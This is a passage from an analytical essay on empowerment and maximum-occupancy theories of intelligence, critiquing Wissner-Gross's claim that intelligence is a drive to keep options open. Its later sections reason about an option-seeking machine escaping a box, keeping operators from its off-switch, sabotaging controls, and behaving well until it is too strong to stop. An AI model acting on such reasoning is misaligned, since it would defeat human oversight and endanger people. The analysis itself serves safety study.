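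The agent built the bridge by repeatedly taking the best next step, and each part of the job happened to raise its empowerment a little. Salge and colleagues point out that it never looked for a good place 15 steps away and worked out how to get there, although an observer would naturally describe the bridge-building as a plan to reach the other side. The method worked because the agent could detect the gain from holding a block, and then from placing it, at once. A program of this kind would fail at a project that required it to give up options for a long time before it could detect any gain, which makes it very different from the patient investor in Wissner-Gross's account.

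*Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* simulates several agents in a continuous space. In these simulations, an agent lost empowerment when it interacted with another agent whose behaviour it could not predict, so agents that maximised empowerment avoided collisions without being given a rule to do so.

### The maximum occupancy principle

An agent that maximises empowerment gathers options but may never use them. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues instead proposed the maximum occupancy principle, which says the goal of behaviour is to keep taking varied actions and visiting varied states for as long as possible. On this view, food and safety matter only because an agent that starves or gets eaten can no longer act.

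The principle gives each state $s$ a value under a policy $\pi$:

$$V_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[u_0+\gamma u_1+\gamma^2 u_2+\cdots\big],\qquad u_t=\alpha H^{\text{act}}_t+\beta H^{\text{next}}_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the variety the agent gains at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the paths the agent might follow from $s$. The first entropy, $H^{\text{act}}_t$, measures how varied the agent's choice of action is at that step. The second, $H^{\text{next}}_t$, measures how unpredictable the next state is once the agent has acted. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each kind of variety counts, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later variety count for less. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that only this measure of how much of the space of paths an agent occupies meets three conditions: rarer paths count for more, the measure is smooth, and the amounts for successive parts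 of a path add up.

An agent rewarded for varying its actions can still strongly prefer one of them. Suppose an agent with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ is about to starve. One of its five actions leads to food, after which it will have five safe actions at every step for ever. The other four lead to death, which has a value of zero. Choosing evenly among five actions earns $\ln 5 = 1.61$ per step, so the future after eating has a value of $1.61/(1-0.9) = 16.1$, or 14.5 when discounted by one step. The best policy in this case chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e$ raised to the discounted value of what follows, so the agent will take a deadly action only about once in half a million times. Once it has eaten, it goes back to choosing evenly.

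The simulated agents behaved much like this. In the simplest experiment, an agent lived on a grid of four rooms, each with a food source. Moving and waiting both used energy. The maximum occupancy agent stored energy and wandered through all four rooms, but went almost directly to food when its energy ran low. An agent rewarded for eating spent most of its time near one food source. The researchers made this second agent act at random just often enough to survive as long as the first, so a difference in lifespan does not explain the result. A third agent, which moved entirely at random, died before exploring much of the grid.

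In another experiment, a cat chased a simulated mouse around a grid. The mouse often lured the cat around an obstacle, which left the food unguarded, and it went clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. A mouse rewarded only for staying alive also lured the cat around the obstacle, but it went clockwise about 90 per cent of the time. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, the maximum occupancy agent swung the pole from side to side within the permitted angle, while the agent rewarded for staying alive kept it nearly vertical.

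These comparisons somewhat favour the new principle, since an agent rewarded only for staying alive has no reason to wander or vary its route. They show that the principle produces variety along with competence, but not that it produces more competence.

The comparison with empowerment is more informative. In the four-room world, an agent maximising empowerment over five steps went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. In the cart-and-pole task, it kept the pole close to upright. Both kinds of agent maximise options in some sense, but the empowerment agent settles down while the other looks restless. To predict how an option-seeking agent will behave, an observer would have to know which measure of options the programmer chose.

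### Noise, a fence and a pet

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also built a version of the slippery floor. In one of the four rooms, agents jumped to random neighbouring cells whatever they did. Agents with a larger $\beta$ spent more time there, because the formula rewards unpredictability even when the agents don't control it. More far-sighted agents spent less time there, because an agent that can't steer can't reliably reach food. Looking further ahead made control valuable to the agents, even though the formula has no term for it. The researchers note that a negative $\beta$, which penalises unpredictable results, would give something close to empowerment.

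The result of the experiment they describe as a basic form of altruism also depends on $\beta$. An agent could open or close a fence with a lever, and a pet that moved at random could roam widely only when the fence was open. With $\beta = 0$, the agent left the fence open about half the time, since working the lever was another way to vary its own actions. With $\beta = 1$, it left the fence open nearly all the time.

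"Altruism" seems too strong a word for this. The pet's wandering made the agent's surroundings more varied, and a machine that scattered leaves might have done the same. Still, the result is a useful contrast with *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, whose agents value control rather than variety and so are hindered by an unpredictable neighbour.

It is also unclear how much of the behaviour comes from the principle itself. In an open space without hazards, a maximum occupancy agent walks at random. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that the interesting behaviour depends on internal states such as energy and on states such as death, from which the agent cannot return. Kiefer similarly argues that the agents' apparent goals depend on a survival instinct implicit in how the model divides the world into actions and states. The programmers decided what would kill the agent and where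 the food would be, even though they did not specify a goal.

### Groups that stick together

*The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, by Richard Mann and Roman Garnett, extends the causal entropic idea to groups. It uses equations and does not simulate agents that seek options. In the simplest case, eight animals choose between two doors. One door leads to four further paths and the other to only one, and nobody knows which is which. Mann and Garnett assume that each animal is equally likely to end up on any of the five paths, and they average over the two possible arrangements. All eight animals then go through the same door about 17 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent if each tossed a coin.

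A more general version gives a rule for an individual that sees $A$ others at one door and $B$ at the other. The individual should join the first group with probability $(A+1)/(A+B+2)$, so an animal that sees three on the left and one on the right goes left two times in three. Experiments with insects, fish and people have found rules of roughly this form, although other studies have found a sharper tendency to follow the majority.

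However, the animals end up together largely because of the averaging. In either arrangement alone, the eight animals choose independently, and they end up together more often because most of them lean toward the better door. Mann and Garnett see no clear reason why an individual animal would want more varied future paths. They use the entropy to describe an observer's uncertainty about what the group will do. Their work therefore gives little support to the idea that intelligent creatures have a drive to keep options open. It also doesn't cover groups whose members want different things, which they list as a limitation.

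### From toy worlds to larger ones

The researchers could not calculate empowerment exactly in the largest block world, though it had only 168 positions. With 12 possible actions at each of 15 steps, there were about 15 quadrillion sequences, and the program tried 1,000 at a time. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) calls empowerment "notoriously expensive to compute" and, like several earlier projects, uses an approximation instead.

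One common approximation measures how strongly small changes in the actions would change the future state, and treats that relation as a straight line. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses this method for groups of agents. The method assumes that each agent has a limited amount of effort and puts it in the directions where it has the most effect. This takes far less computation than trying every sequence of actions, but a straight line is most reliable for small departures from what would have happened anyway. It could easily miss an option that appears only after a large change, such as getting to the far side of a wall the agent hasn't climbed yet.

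Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' most ambitious test of their principle used a simulated four-legged robot. They used a neural network to estimate values they could not calculate exactly, and ended the episode whenever the robot fell over or its body rose too high. The robot learned to stand and walk, and sometimes to jump and spin, with no reward for any of these. When they added food and hunger, it went directly to the food and then roamed around. This is an advance on grids, but walking is a modest achievement compared with the animal puzzles of 2013, and even more so compared with the range of things people do.

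The horizon limits these agents too. In the experiment with the box, an agent looking five steps ahead got no extra empowerment from a box six cells away. On a uniform grid, empowerment grows slowly as the horizon lengthens. Klyubin and colleagues observed in 2008 that it then jumps when something the agent can manipulate comes within range. So an agent with a short horizon could pass near the most useful object in its world without using it.

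Most of these agents were also given an accurate model of how their world worked, which no animal gets. Salge and colleagues gave theirs an exact one. They also considered an agent that can move in four directions on an endless grid. It has two bits of empowerment if it knows its position and none if it has no idea where it is, because then it can't predict what it will observe after any action. More recent work has started to relax the assumption that agents can see everything. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, agents act on beliefs about what is hidden from them, and switch between seeking food and exploring depending on their energy and beliefs.

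Learning the model itself is harder, because an agent can mistake its own ignorance for randomness. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that avoids an unfamiliar place because it can't reliably predict what its actions would do there. The place might be truly random, like the slippery floor, or it might offer many options that the agent would discover by going in. An agent that simply maximised its current estimate of empowerment would stay out in both cases.

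## Is intelligence itself a drive to keep options open?

Option-seeking agents can balance a pole, bridge a stream of lava and head for food when their energy runs low. But Wissner-Gross claims that all intelligence is a drive to keep options open, so he needs evidence from systems that people already agree are good at something difficult. His best candidates are programs that play the board game Go.

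### One rule, many behaviours

Wissner-Gross and Freer used the same formula in all four of their simulations, without giving the software a separate goal for each. Wissner-Gross told Inside Science that the software "self-determines what its own objective is".

In a video from Wissner-Gross's talk, the software also played Pong against itself, kept a social network connected while friends drifted apart, sent a fleet of ships through the Panama Canal, and traded what the narration calls a "simulated" stock. He said the formula was probably the closest thing to an *E = mc²* for intelligence that he had seen.

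He also offered a thought experiment in which aliens have watched the Earth for billions of years but know nothing about its inhabitants. They see asteroids strike the planet until roughly the year 2000, after which asteroids on a collision course swerve or blow up. The aliens would need a physical theory to explain the change, and Wissner-Gross thinks finding it is the same problem as understanding the physical nature of intelligence.

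A theory that explains pole-balancing, trading and planetary defence with one equation would be a great achievement, but these examples are weak evidence for it. The asteroids would also swerve if the Earth's inhabitants simply wanted to stay alive to do other things. The simulations have a similar weakness. In *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces*, a 2013 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that any program that maximises some quantity in a simulated world is likely to solve some problems. Another compared the software to a program that played Nintendo games by maximising a value in the console's memory. That program did very well at some games, but the commenter doubted that it could become a general player.

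### What do Go programs maximise?

Go is a better test because other people built the Go programs, for other reasons, and they played well. Wissner-Gross and Freer wrote that computers had started to beat human opponents at such games "by maximizing accessible future game states". In a favourable account that April, Ball (2013) explained that a good program might avoid getting trapped by looking for the strategy that gives the player the most options at all later points.

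Good chess and Go players often keep their options open. A chess player whose pieces can move freely usually has a better position than one whose pieces block each other. In Go, strong players often leave part of the board unsettled so they can decide later how to play there.

For their statement about Go, Wissner-Gross and Freer cite Gelly, Kocsis, Schoenauer and colleagues (2012), in *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, who describe a method called Monte Carlo tree search. From the current position, the program plays out many imaginary games to the end, partly at random, and records the results. In the simplest version, it scores each possible move $a$ as

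$$\text{value of } a = \frac{W(a)}{N(a)}$$

Here $N(a)$ is the number of imaginary games that began with move $a$, and $W(a)$ is the total reward from those games. If a win earns 1 and a loss earns 0, the value is the share of games won. The program gets a reward only at the end of a game, so it gets none for having many moves available.

Suppose one move leaves 1,000 equally likely continuations, of which 400 win, and another leaves ten, of which nine win. The program scores the first move at 0.4 and the second at 0.9, so it plays the second. It has given up 99 per cent of its possible futures and nearly 98 per cent of its winning ones. A program that maximised accessible future game states would have played the first.

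Wissner-Gross told io9 that the programs preserve the greatest fraction of possible wins. That description is therefore more accurate than the one in his paper, but it presupposes the goal of winning. If a programmer reversed the reward, so that a loss earned 1 and a win earned 0, the same method would look just as skilfully for ways to lose.

There is still some truth in the idea. Gelly and colleagues say it is worthwhile to steer toward "states with many available winning strategies", because real opponents make mistakes. They add that the difference between an easy win and a hard one doesn't matter against a perfect opponent. They describe a refined version of the method that, given enough imaginary games, finds the true value of every position. By that standard, a position with one guaranteed way to win is worth as much as one with a thousand. So the preference for many ways of winning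 fades as the program's play approaches perfection, which is the opposite of what we would expect if intelligence were a matter of keeping options open.

The same refined version gives a bonus to moves it has rarely tried, which looks a little like a drive for variety. The bonus is there so that a few unlucky results don't rule out a good move. But it only affects which games the program simulates, and its purpose is to find out which move wins.

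To explain where goals come from, Wissner-Gross applied his tunnel example to chess and said that a player tries to win for the sake of accomplishments outside the game. That could be true of a professional who needs the prize money, but it can't be true of the Go programs, which do nothing outside the game and receive their only reward when it ends. They play to win because their designers made winning the goal.

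### Marcus and Davis's critique, and the names of the discs

Marcus and Davis attacked Wissner-Gross's broader claims in the *New Yorker* in 2013. Ball at first objected, but after watching the video he conceded that he "may have spoken too hastily". He decided that they were mainly criticising what Wissner-Gross had said outside the paper, and that they had reason to be sceptical because Wissner-Gross seemed to be trying to go much too far too quickly.

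Ball quotes Davis as saying the disagreement arises because physicists and AI researchers want different things from a theory. A physicist may like a simple equation that produces something resembling elementary intelligence. Davis and Marcus wanted theories that explain or compute as much as the best available ones. They cared very little about simplicity, which useful psychological theories and AI programs rarely have.

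Davis's standard seems right for the identity claim. A simple equation can be worth studying even if it covers only a few cases, but a claim about all intelligence has to cover the hard cases too. Ball compared the paper to simple mechanical models that produce something like walking on two legs. This comparison is a reasonable defence of the simulations, but it doesn't support the identity claim, because such a model can walk without showing how people walk, let alone what walking is.

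Ball also noticed how much the video relied on comparisons with real animals. Those comparisons depend on the labels the researchers gave the discs. A commenter on LessWrong said, in effect, that the researchers ran the simulation, saw where the discs ended up, and then called one a hand, one a tool and one a piece of food, so that the result looked like something a clever creature would want.

Wissner-Gross and Freer did have the roles in mind from the start, since they designed the puzzle to resemble tests on chimpanzees and crows. But the calculation doesn't use the names. Suppose the tube had held two identical stuck discs, and the researchers had called one a grub and the other a wasp. The force would have pushed just as hard toward freeing the wasp as toward freeing the grub. A hungry crow would try to get only the grub, and we couldn't explain why without mentioning what the crow wants.

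A defender could reply that a richer simulation would include hunger and stings. The grub would then preserve the crow's futures by keeping it alive, while the wasp might end them. This is a good reply, and it gets some support from the maximum occupancy agents that went to food when their energy ran low. So the objection about names undermines the 2013 evidence but doesn't refute the identity claim. Refuting that claim takes a case in which the intelligent choice leaves fewer options.

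### The motorway and the side streets

A driver can get to a town by motorway or by side streets. The motorway takes 30 minutes and has three exits, so she can leave at one of them or stay on, which gives her four choices, or 2 bits. The side streets take 50 minutes and pass 40 junctions, each with two ways to continue, and all of these routes lead to the town. That gives her about 1.1 trillion routes, or 40 bits. If she only wants to get there, she should take the motorway. A program that maximised the variety of her paths during the journey would send her down the side streets.

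The natural reply is that the program doesn't look far enough ahead. The motorway saves her 20 minutes, which she can use for other things.

Suppose she can choose among four things to do in town every ten minutes. The 20 minutes she saves by taking the motorway give her two more of these choices, worth 4 bits. The side streets are still ahead by 34 bits, even if every choice on the motorway leaves her equally free afterwards. Looking ahead a day or a year doesn't narrow the gap, because once she would have arrived by either route, she gains new choices at the same rate.

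The longer horizon helps if being late has lasting effects. For example, she might be driving to an interview for a job that would give her one extra two-way choice every day. The motorway then scores higher after 35 days. The longer horizon can also help if the program measures empowerment instead, because a fast road can then score higher once it brings enough new places within reach.

A defender of the identity claim can therefore nearly always find some horizon and some measure that favour the sensible choice, which makes the claim hard to test. Wissner-Gross and Freer require only that the horizon be longer than the system's own typical time. That time is easy to calculate for a swinging pole, but for a driver it could be a minute or a lifetime. If the defender chooses the horizon after seeing which road was sensible, the claim would fit either road. To make a prediction, the defender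 would have to fix the horizon and the measure in advance, for example by inferring them from some of the driver's choices, and use them to predict the rest.

The problem extends beyond roads, because finishing almost any task closes options. A sculptor could carve a block of marble into a horse, a saint or a fountain, but each cut rules out some possibilities. An agent that valued only the possibilities in the block would never start carving. The longer horizon helps here too, if the sculptor sells the statue and the money opens more options than the marble did.

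But some people don't have a longer horizon. A mathematician with a week to live might spend it writing out a proof, and nobody would think her less intelligent for it, even though the proof gives her no further options. A defender of the theory could say that it gives other mathematicians more options, but would then have to explain whose options count and why she should care about theirs. The ordinary explanation, that she wants people to have the proof, is much simpler.

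### Does the best possible agent maximise empowerment?

The examples don't show that intelligence is itself a drive to keep options open, but a mathematical argument might. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) argues that an ideal agent called AIXI maximises a form of empowerment. If this is right, the best possible agent would try to keep its options open, and the claim would look much more plausible.

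The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised AIXI as a theoretical standard for AI. It considers every environment that a computer program could describe, and gives each one a weight based partly on how well it fits what has happened so far. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \sum_{\nu} w(\nu\,|\,h_{<t})\,Q^*_\nu(h_{<t},a)$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is everything the agent has done, seen and received so far. Each $\nu$ is a possible environment, and $w$ is its weight. $Q^*_\nu$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment if it takes action $a$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. No real computer could carry out the full calculation.

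Hayashi and Takahashi work with a variant of AIXI called Self-AIXI, which learns from experience instead of searching every possible future. It keeps a weighted mixture of policies, $\zeta$, that predicts its own actions. They add a penalty for the difference between this mixture and the best possible policy, $\pi^*$. They measure this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\zeta)$, which is zero when the two match and positive otherwise.

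The connection with empowerment comes from a common shortcut. To calculate empowerment exactly, a program must work out how likely each series of actions is, given the outcome that followed. Programmers often approximate these probabilities instead, and the result is variational empowerment. Hayashi and Takahashi equate the exact probabilities with the best policy, $\pi^*$, and the approximate ones with the mixture, $\zeta$. Their central equation then becomes, in simplified notation,

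$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{var}} = \mathcal{I} - \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_i\,\|\,\zeta_i)$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the true empowerment and the sum runs over the steps up to the planning horizon. (They also average the divergence over possible outcomes.) The divergence can't be negative, so variational empowerment is never higher than the true value.

They then argue that, as the agent learns, its mixture approaches the best policy and the divergence falls to zero. They say this is equivalent to maximising variational empowerment and conclude that AIXI "emerges as an agent that maximizes empowerment".

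This conclusion does not follow. When the divergence reaches zero, the approximation becomes exact, but the true empowerment, $\mathcal{I}$, remains whatever it was. The maximum in their equation is over possible approximations, for an agent in a given situation. It is not over the situations that the agent could move to. Some made-up numbers show the difference:

| Situation | True empowerment | Divergence | Variational empowerment |
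|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow corridor, before learning | 1 bit | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Narrow corridor, after learning | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Open hall, before learning | 3 bits | 0.5 bits | 2.5 bits |

Learning takes the agent from the first row to the second, but nothing in the argument implies that the agent will move from the corridor to the hall. An agent can perfect its map of a place with few options without moving to a place with more.

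The agent might even have good reason to give up its options. Suppose it receives a reward only while it sits in a cell whose door locks behind it for good, and nothing it does inside changes what it observes. The best policy is to walk in. An agent that has learned this policy perfectly has a divergence of zero, so its variational empowerment is as high as any approximation could make it. But that value is zero bits, because the agent has no options left.

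The argument also has problems before the last step. The empowerment formula uses the exact probabilities of actions given the outcome they led to, while a policy gives the probabilities of the next action given the current situation. These are generally different, so Hayashi and Takahashi can't equate them. The divergence also need not vanish. The earlier result they rely on shows that Self-AIXI will eventually earn as much reward as the best policy, but two agents can earn the same reward by different actions. And, as Hayashi and Takahashi acknowledge, setting the weight of their added penalty to zero gives back the original Self-AIXI, which seeks reward without that penalty.

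They illustrate their view with an agent that must choose between two regions with the same short-term reward, one of which gives it more control. An agent that values empowerment for its own sake would choose that region. AIXI might well choose it too, but because an agent that isn't sure where later rewards will turn up does better if it can reach more places. AIXI does everything for the sake of reward, so it supports this instrumental claim better than the identity claim.

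### Why would an option-seeker stay alive?

Defenders of the identity claim could answer that an agent's goals themselves come from the drive to keep options open, because it has to eat and avoid danger to have any options later. Kiefer's point about a built-in survival instinct is a problem for this answer, because it means that maximising entropy produces goal-directed behaviour only if the agent is constrained to keep existing.

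In the maximum occupancy experiments, a dead agent stayed in a single state for ever, so death had no variety and no value. But Kiefer points out that when a real animal dies, the boundary between its body and its surroundings breaks down, and its matter can end up in far more arrangements than before. Death is therefore a state of higher physical entropy, and an agent that simply maximised entropy should favour death.

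The starving agent in the earlier example almost always ate, because the future after eating was worth 16.1 and death was worth nothing. Now suppose that the formula also counts the unpredictability of the next state ($\beta = 1$), that the living agent's moves have fully predictable results, and that its dead body moves at random among six equally likely states at each step. Death is then worth $\ln 6/(1-0.9) = 17.9$, and the agent chooses one of the deadly actions about 95 per cent of the time.

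The published experiments avoided this mostly by setting $\beta$ to zero, so that only the variety of the agent's own actions counted, and a dead agent takes no actions. But the formula then relies on a distinction between the agent and everything else, which Kiefer calls a "sense of self".

Kiefer is still sympathetic to the general idea. He regards maximising entropy under local constraints as the kernel of intelligence, and he thinks exploration is at least as fundamental as the pursuit of useful outcomes. But his constraints shape behaviour much as goals do in other theories. He discusses active inference, a theory in which agents act to keep their observations close to what they expect from their model of the world. An animal might expect a normal body temperature, for instance, and Kiefer notes that these built-in preferences can work much like explicit rewards. Two creatures with the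 same drive for variety but different preferences would lead very different lives, so an observer couldn't predict either life from the drive alone.

### What remains of the identity claim

io9 described Wissner-Gross's principle as a conjecture, and it seems unlikely to be true as a statement about all intelligence. The Go programs are the clearest evidence against it. They had no drive for variety and no instinct to survive, yet by 2012 they played at the level of strong amateurs on the full-sized board. Someone could refuse to call them intelligent for that reason, but this would only be a decision about how to use the word.

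Option-seeking is still one useful ingredient of intelligence among several, alongside the ability to give up options at the right moment. An agent benefits from keeping its options open when it doesn't yet know what it will need, or when its needs will change over time. A designer who can't say in advance what the agent should do could reasonably build in a drive to keep options open. Such a drive may be part of why curious animals and children do so well in unfamiliar places.

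Wissner-Gross's view that intelligent machines may inherently resist confinement also loses most of its support. If a program can play brilliantly without any goal that extends beyond the game, there is no general reason why a capable machine must resist its limits. But a machine with a drive to keep its options open could still be dangerous. Engineers have already built small agents with only this drive, and they could try to build much more capable ones.

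## Would a machine that wanted only more options endanger people?

Perhaps the most capable option-seeker so far plays Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials, make tools and fight off monsters. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) rewarded it only for reaching states from which it could carry out many different skills. It gathered wood, made tools, and learned to dodge or kill zombies and skeletons. Early in training, it built a kind of house out of plants and crafting tables. It unlocked seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements per episode, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier agent that explored without outside rewards.

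The examples of house-building and fighting each come from a single training run, and there are no people in Crafter. But the agent killed zombies because they can kill it, and a dead agent has no options. An agent rewarded only for staying alive also learned to survive, but it didn't learn the more complex crafting. The drive for options made the first agent acquire things as well as protect itself.

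A much more capable machine with only this drive would treat people well if they added more to its options than they took away, and badly if they took away more than they added, though it would have no reason to hate them.

### Boxes and pogo sticks

Wissner-Gross's prediction that AIs will resist being boxed has little support as a claim about all intelligent machines, but it fits a machine that wants only more options rather well. A locked door limits the states such a machine can reach, which gives it a reason to get past the door. It would try to escape only if it also knew there was something outside, looked far enough ahead to get there, and valued what it would find. For example, Ji and colleagues counted only changes to their agent's inventory as options, so an agent like that would care about an open door only if going through it changed what it could carry or make.

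How much the machine would risk to escape depends on whether it maximises the number of states it can reach or its empowerment, which is the logarithm of that number. Suppose it can reach about a million states inside its box, which is 20 bits of empowerment, and about a billion outside, which is 30 bits. If it tries to escape and fails, its operators will switch it off for good, which leaves it with zero bits. A machine that maximises its expected empowerment will try only if its chance of success is above two in three. The logarithm makes it much more cautious than a machine that counts the states themselves, which will try if its chance is above about one in a thousand. But if the machine expects its operators to switch it off next week anyway, and looks that far ahead, it gains almost nothing by staying and will try even if its chance of success is tiny.

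Wissner-Gross also told io9 about an earlier version of his balancing experiment, in which the agent was on a pogo stick. The software found that it could "break" the simulation by pushing up and down repeatedly in a particular way. He said this could be seen, in some mathematical sense, as "an early example of an AI trying to break out of a box".

It is unclear from the interview what broke. Simulated physics often goes wrong when objects move very fast or hit each other at odd angles, so the pogo stick may have gained an impossible amount of energy and flown off. A program rewarded for bouncing high might have triggered the same fault. Even if it happened just as Wissner-Gross described, the agent had no way to represent the computer or the room around it, and breaking the simulation gave it no access to either.

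The story does illustrate a smaller point, that a program searching through possible futures works with the rules as the programmer wrote them, including the mistakes. If a box has a hole that its builders overlooked, a search for more futures is a good way to find it. But this is an anecdote, and without the code or a published description nobody can check whether the search for futures had anything to do with the fault.

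### Trading algorithms

Wissner-Gross looked to finance for clues about how friendly such a machine would be. He told io9 that specialised superhuman intelligences already do most of the trading by volume, compete with each other for scarce resources, and have become "somewhat apathetic to human economies". In his view, the fastest ones have separated from the human economy because events on a human timescale hardly affect their success. In *Engines Of Freedom*, a 2015 essay for Edge, he puts the boundary with the human economy at half a second, below which algorithms trade mainly with each other.

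He gives no data for this in either place. A bigger problem with the analogy is that the owner of a trading algorithm built it to make a profit. Wissner-Gross writes that wealth is arguably just a measure of freedom, but the profits give that freedom to the owner. The algorithm does not spend them on a faster computer for itself.

This weakens the lessons he draws about regulation. He suggests that circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply, could develop into a central power to cut AIs off from the outside world. He also suggests that rules requiring large traders to report their positions could lead to licences for advanced AIs. A trading program has reason to sabotage a circuit breaker only when doing so is profitable, but a machine that wanted options for their own sake would nearly always have a reason, because the breaker could take its options away. So experience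 with trading programs is weak evidence of whether such a machine would accept the same controls.

### When people are useful

People can add to a machine's options by repairing it, supplying it with electricity or doing jobs it can't do. They can also limit its options by getting in its way or switching it off. The table gives a made-up example in which options are measured by empowerment. On its own, the machine can reliably bring about any one of 1,024 outcomes.

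| Who else is there | Machine's empowerment |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 bits |
| A helper who will carry out any one of eight requests | 13 bits |
| The same helper, with a 10 per cent chance of switching the machine off before its actions take effect | 11.7 bits |
| Someone who doesn't help and has the same chance of switching it off | 9 bits |

The machine is better off with the helper than alone, even if she may switch it off, so it has a reason to keep her alive and well enough to work. But it would do better still if she couldn't reach the switch, so her usefulness protects her freedom much less than it protects her life.

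The protection also ends if the machine finds a replacement for the helper. If it builds a robot that can do the same eight jobs, it can have 13 bits without her, and her access to the switch reduces that by 1.3 bits. If machines came to run an economy that didn't need people, as Wissner-Gross thinks has begun to happen in trading, people would lose this protection.

He argues in the essay that such machines should have "great empathy for humans", because understanding our feelings will help them with goals that require our cooperation. They probably would have a reason to understand us, but a con artist also understands his victims' feelings. "Empathy" suggests that the machine would care how people feel, and the argument gives it a reason to care only about what they will do.

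A machine that valued variety instead of control might give people more freedom, like the agent that left a fence open for its pet in the experiment by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues. But the fence didn't restrict the agent's own movements, and the pet couldn't hurt it. We can't tell from the experiment whether the agent would have opened the fence for the cat that hunted the simulated mouse.

### Does cooperation open more futures?

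Wissner-Gross expects cooperation to emerge wherever it opens more futures, as in his puzzle with the two discs and the string. We therefore need to know how often cooperation does open more futures. *Empowerment*, the 2013 introduction to the subject, reports that when several agents selfishly maximise their empowerment, the result depends heavily on the situation. In some cases they all end up with high empowerment. In others they settle into something like a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

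*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* describes a test in which two agents each controlled a pendulum by twisting its hinge. An elastic tendon joined the pendulums at their tips. Each agent tried to maximise its control over its own pendulum's angle, looking 1.3 seconds ahead. As with the pole on a cart, an agent has the most control when its pendulum is upright.

When one agent was much stronger, it usually swung its pendulum upright and held it there, and the tendon kept the weaker agent from doing the same. When their strengths were similar, both could end up upright, though each generally had less empowerment than the dominant agent in an unequal pair. They could share the upright position because neither was strong enough to hold the other down, so their cooperation gives people little reason to expect the same from a much stronger machine.

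The stronger agent held the other pendulum down because its calculation treated the other agent's actions as noise that interfered with its own control, and this reduced the noise. It had no separate goal of dominating the other agent. Each agent chose its next move as if the other would do nothing, so the experiment leaves out threats, promises and revenge, which often help weaker people restrain stronger ones.

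The same researchers also simulated a flock of 125 agents that tended to line up with their neighbours. When no agent sought empowerment, the whole flock ended up moving in the same direction, and each agent lost most of its control over its heading. When each agent sought control over its own heading, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and the agents kept much more control on average. No agent dominated the others, which might be expected because they were equally strong and affected only their neighbours.

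Designers can also build in cooperation or hostility. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020) trained simulated agents with an added reward for being able to influence one another. In one test, where three cars had to merge and avoid obstacles, the agents coordinated better and got into fewer dangerous situations. The researchers note that designers could also train agents to minimise their opponents' empowerment. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018) had already proposed this for video game villains, which would increase their own options while reducing the player's. A machine that wanted only its own options would have neither of these motives.

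Looking further ahead doesn't reliably make such a machine safer. A machine that looks only a few seconds ahead can't plan to take over anything, though it might crush someone by accident. One that looks a few months ahead may predict retaliation and behave well while people are strong enough to stop it. One that looks decades ahead may also predict that it could become too strong for retaliation to stop it. Its good behaviour in the early years would then be poor evidence of how it would behave later.

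### What irreversibility protects

In *Engines of Freedom*, Wissner-Gross argues that destructive behaviour would be "highly unintelligent" because it tends to be hard to reverse and so reduces future freedom of action. For example, a machine that spares people can still change its mind later, which it can't do after killing everybody.

A machine that isn't sure what it will need has a reason not to destroy people, because they are complicated and hard to replace. But that reason applies only to things the machine might use. If it couldn't use people, directly or indirectly, it would lose very few options by destroying them.

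The block-world experiments of Salge and colleagues illustrate this with agents that have different bodies. The flying agent permanently destroyed blocks because it had no use for them. The researchers then calculated how much empowerment each rebuilt world would give to an agent with a different body. The climbing agent's world was occasionally good for a flying agent too, but it usually offered the other agents less. The flying agent's world was also poor for the others. None of the agents aimed to harm anyone, but each changed the world to suit its own body, and its calculations did not include the effects on agents with other bodies.

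The argument also doesn't rule out milder harms. The machine could imprison people and release them later, so imprisonment keeps its options open in a way that killing doesn't. It could also take over a power station and later give it back. If the machine cared only about avoiding irreversible actions, it would prefer imprisoning people to killing them, but it wouldn't necessarily prefer to leave them free.

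The machine would not refuse every irreversible act either. Losing half of the outcomes it can bring about reduces its empowerment by only one bit. A machine with 30 bits could lose 99.9 per cent of its outcomes and still have about 20 bits. It might accept a loss like that to remove a serious risk of being switched off.

Wissner-Gross's last reassurance is meant for even the most selfish machines. He suggests that by treating people well, a machine can make it more likely that it lives in a universe where higher intelligences will treat it well. The idea seems to be that the machine's own behaviour is evidence of how greater minds behave. This requires the machine to believe that such minds may exist and reason as it does. It also requires a different kind of drive, because empowerment counts only what the machine's actions cause. Being kind to people wouldn't cause a distant superior mind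 to be kind, even if it were evidence of that mind's kindness.

### Giving the options to people instead

Perhaps because these reassurances are uncertain, Wissner-Gross also suggests that, for safety, we consider building machines that maximise humanity's future freedom of action instead of their own. He expects this to reproduce Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that forbid robots to harm people, as a "happy side effect".

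Researchers have since tried a small version of this, in which an assistant maximises one person's options without needing to know what the person wants. *AvE* (2020), by Du and colleagues, gives the example of a robot that opens doors to give a person more places to go. The researchers believed they were the first to use empowerment successfully to assist real people. Their method couldn't beat an assistant that already knew the person's goal, but it offered a way to help when the goal was hard to guess.

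Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to an assistant that suggests computer code. They wanted it to write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer had a real decision to make. They took programs that were already written, chose a point in each, and trained the assistant to produce the longest continuation that satisfied

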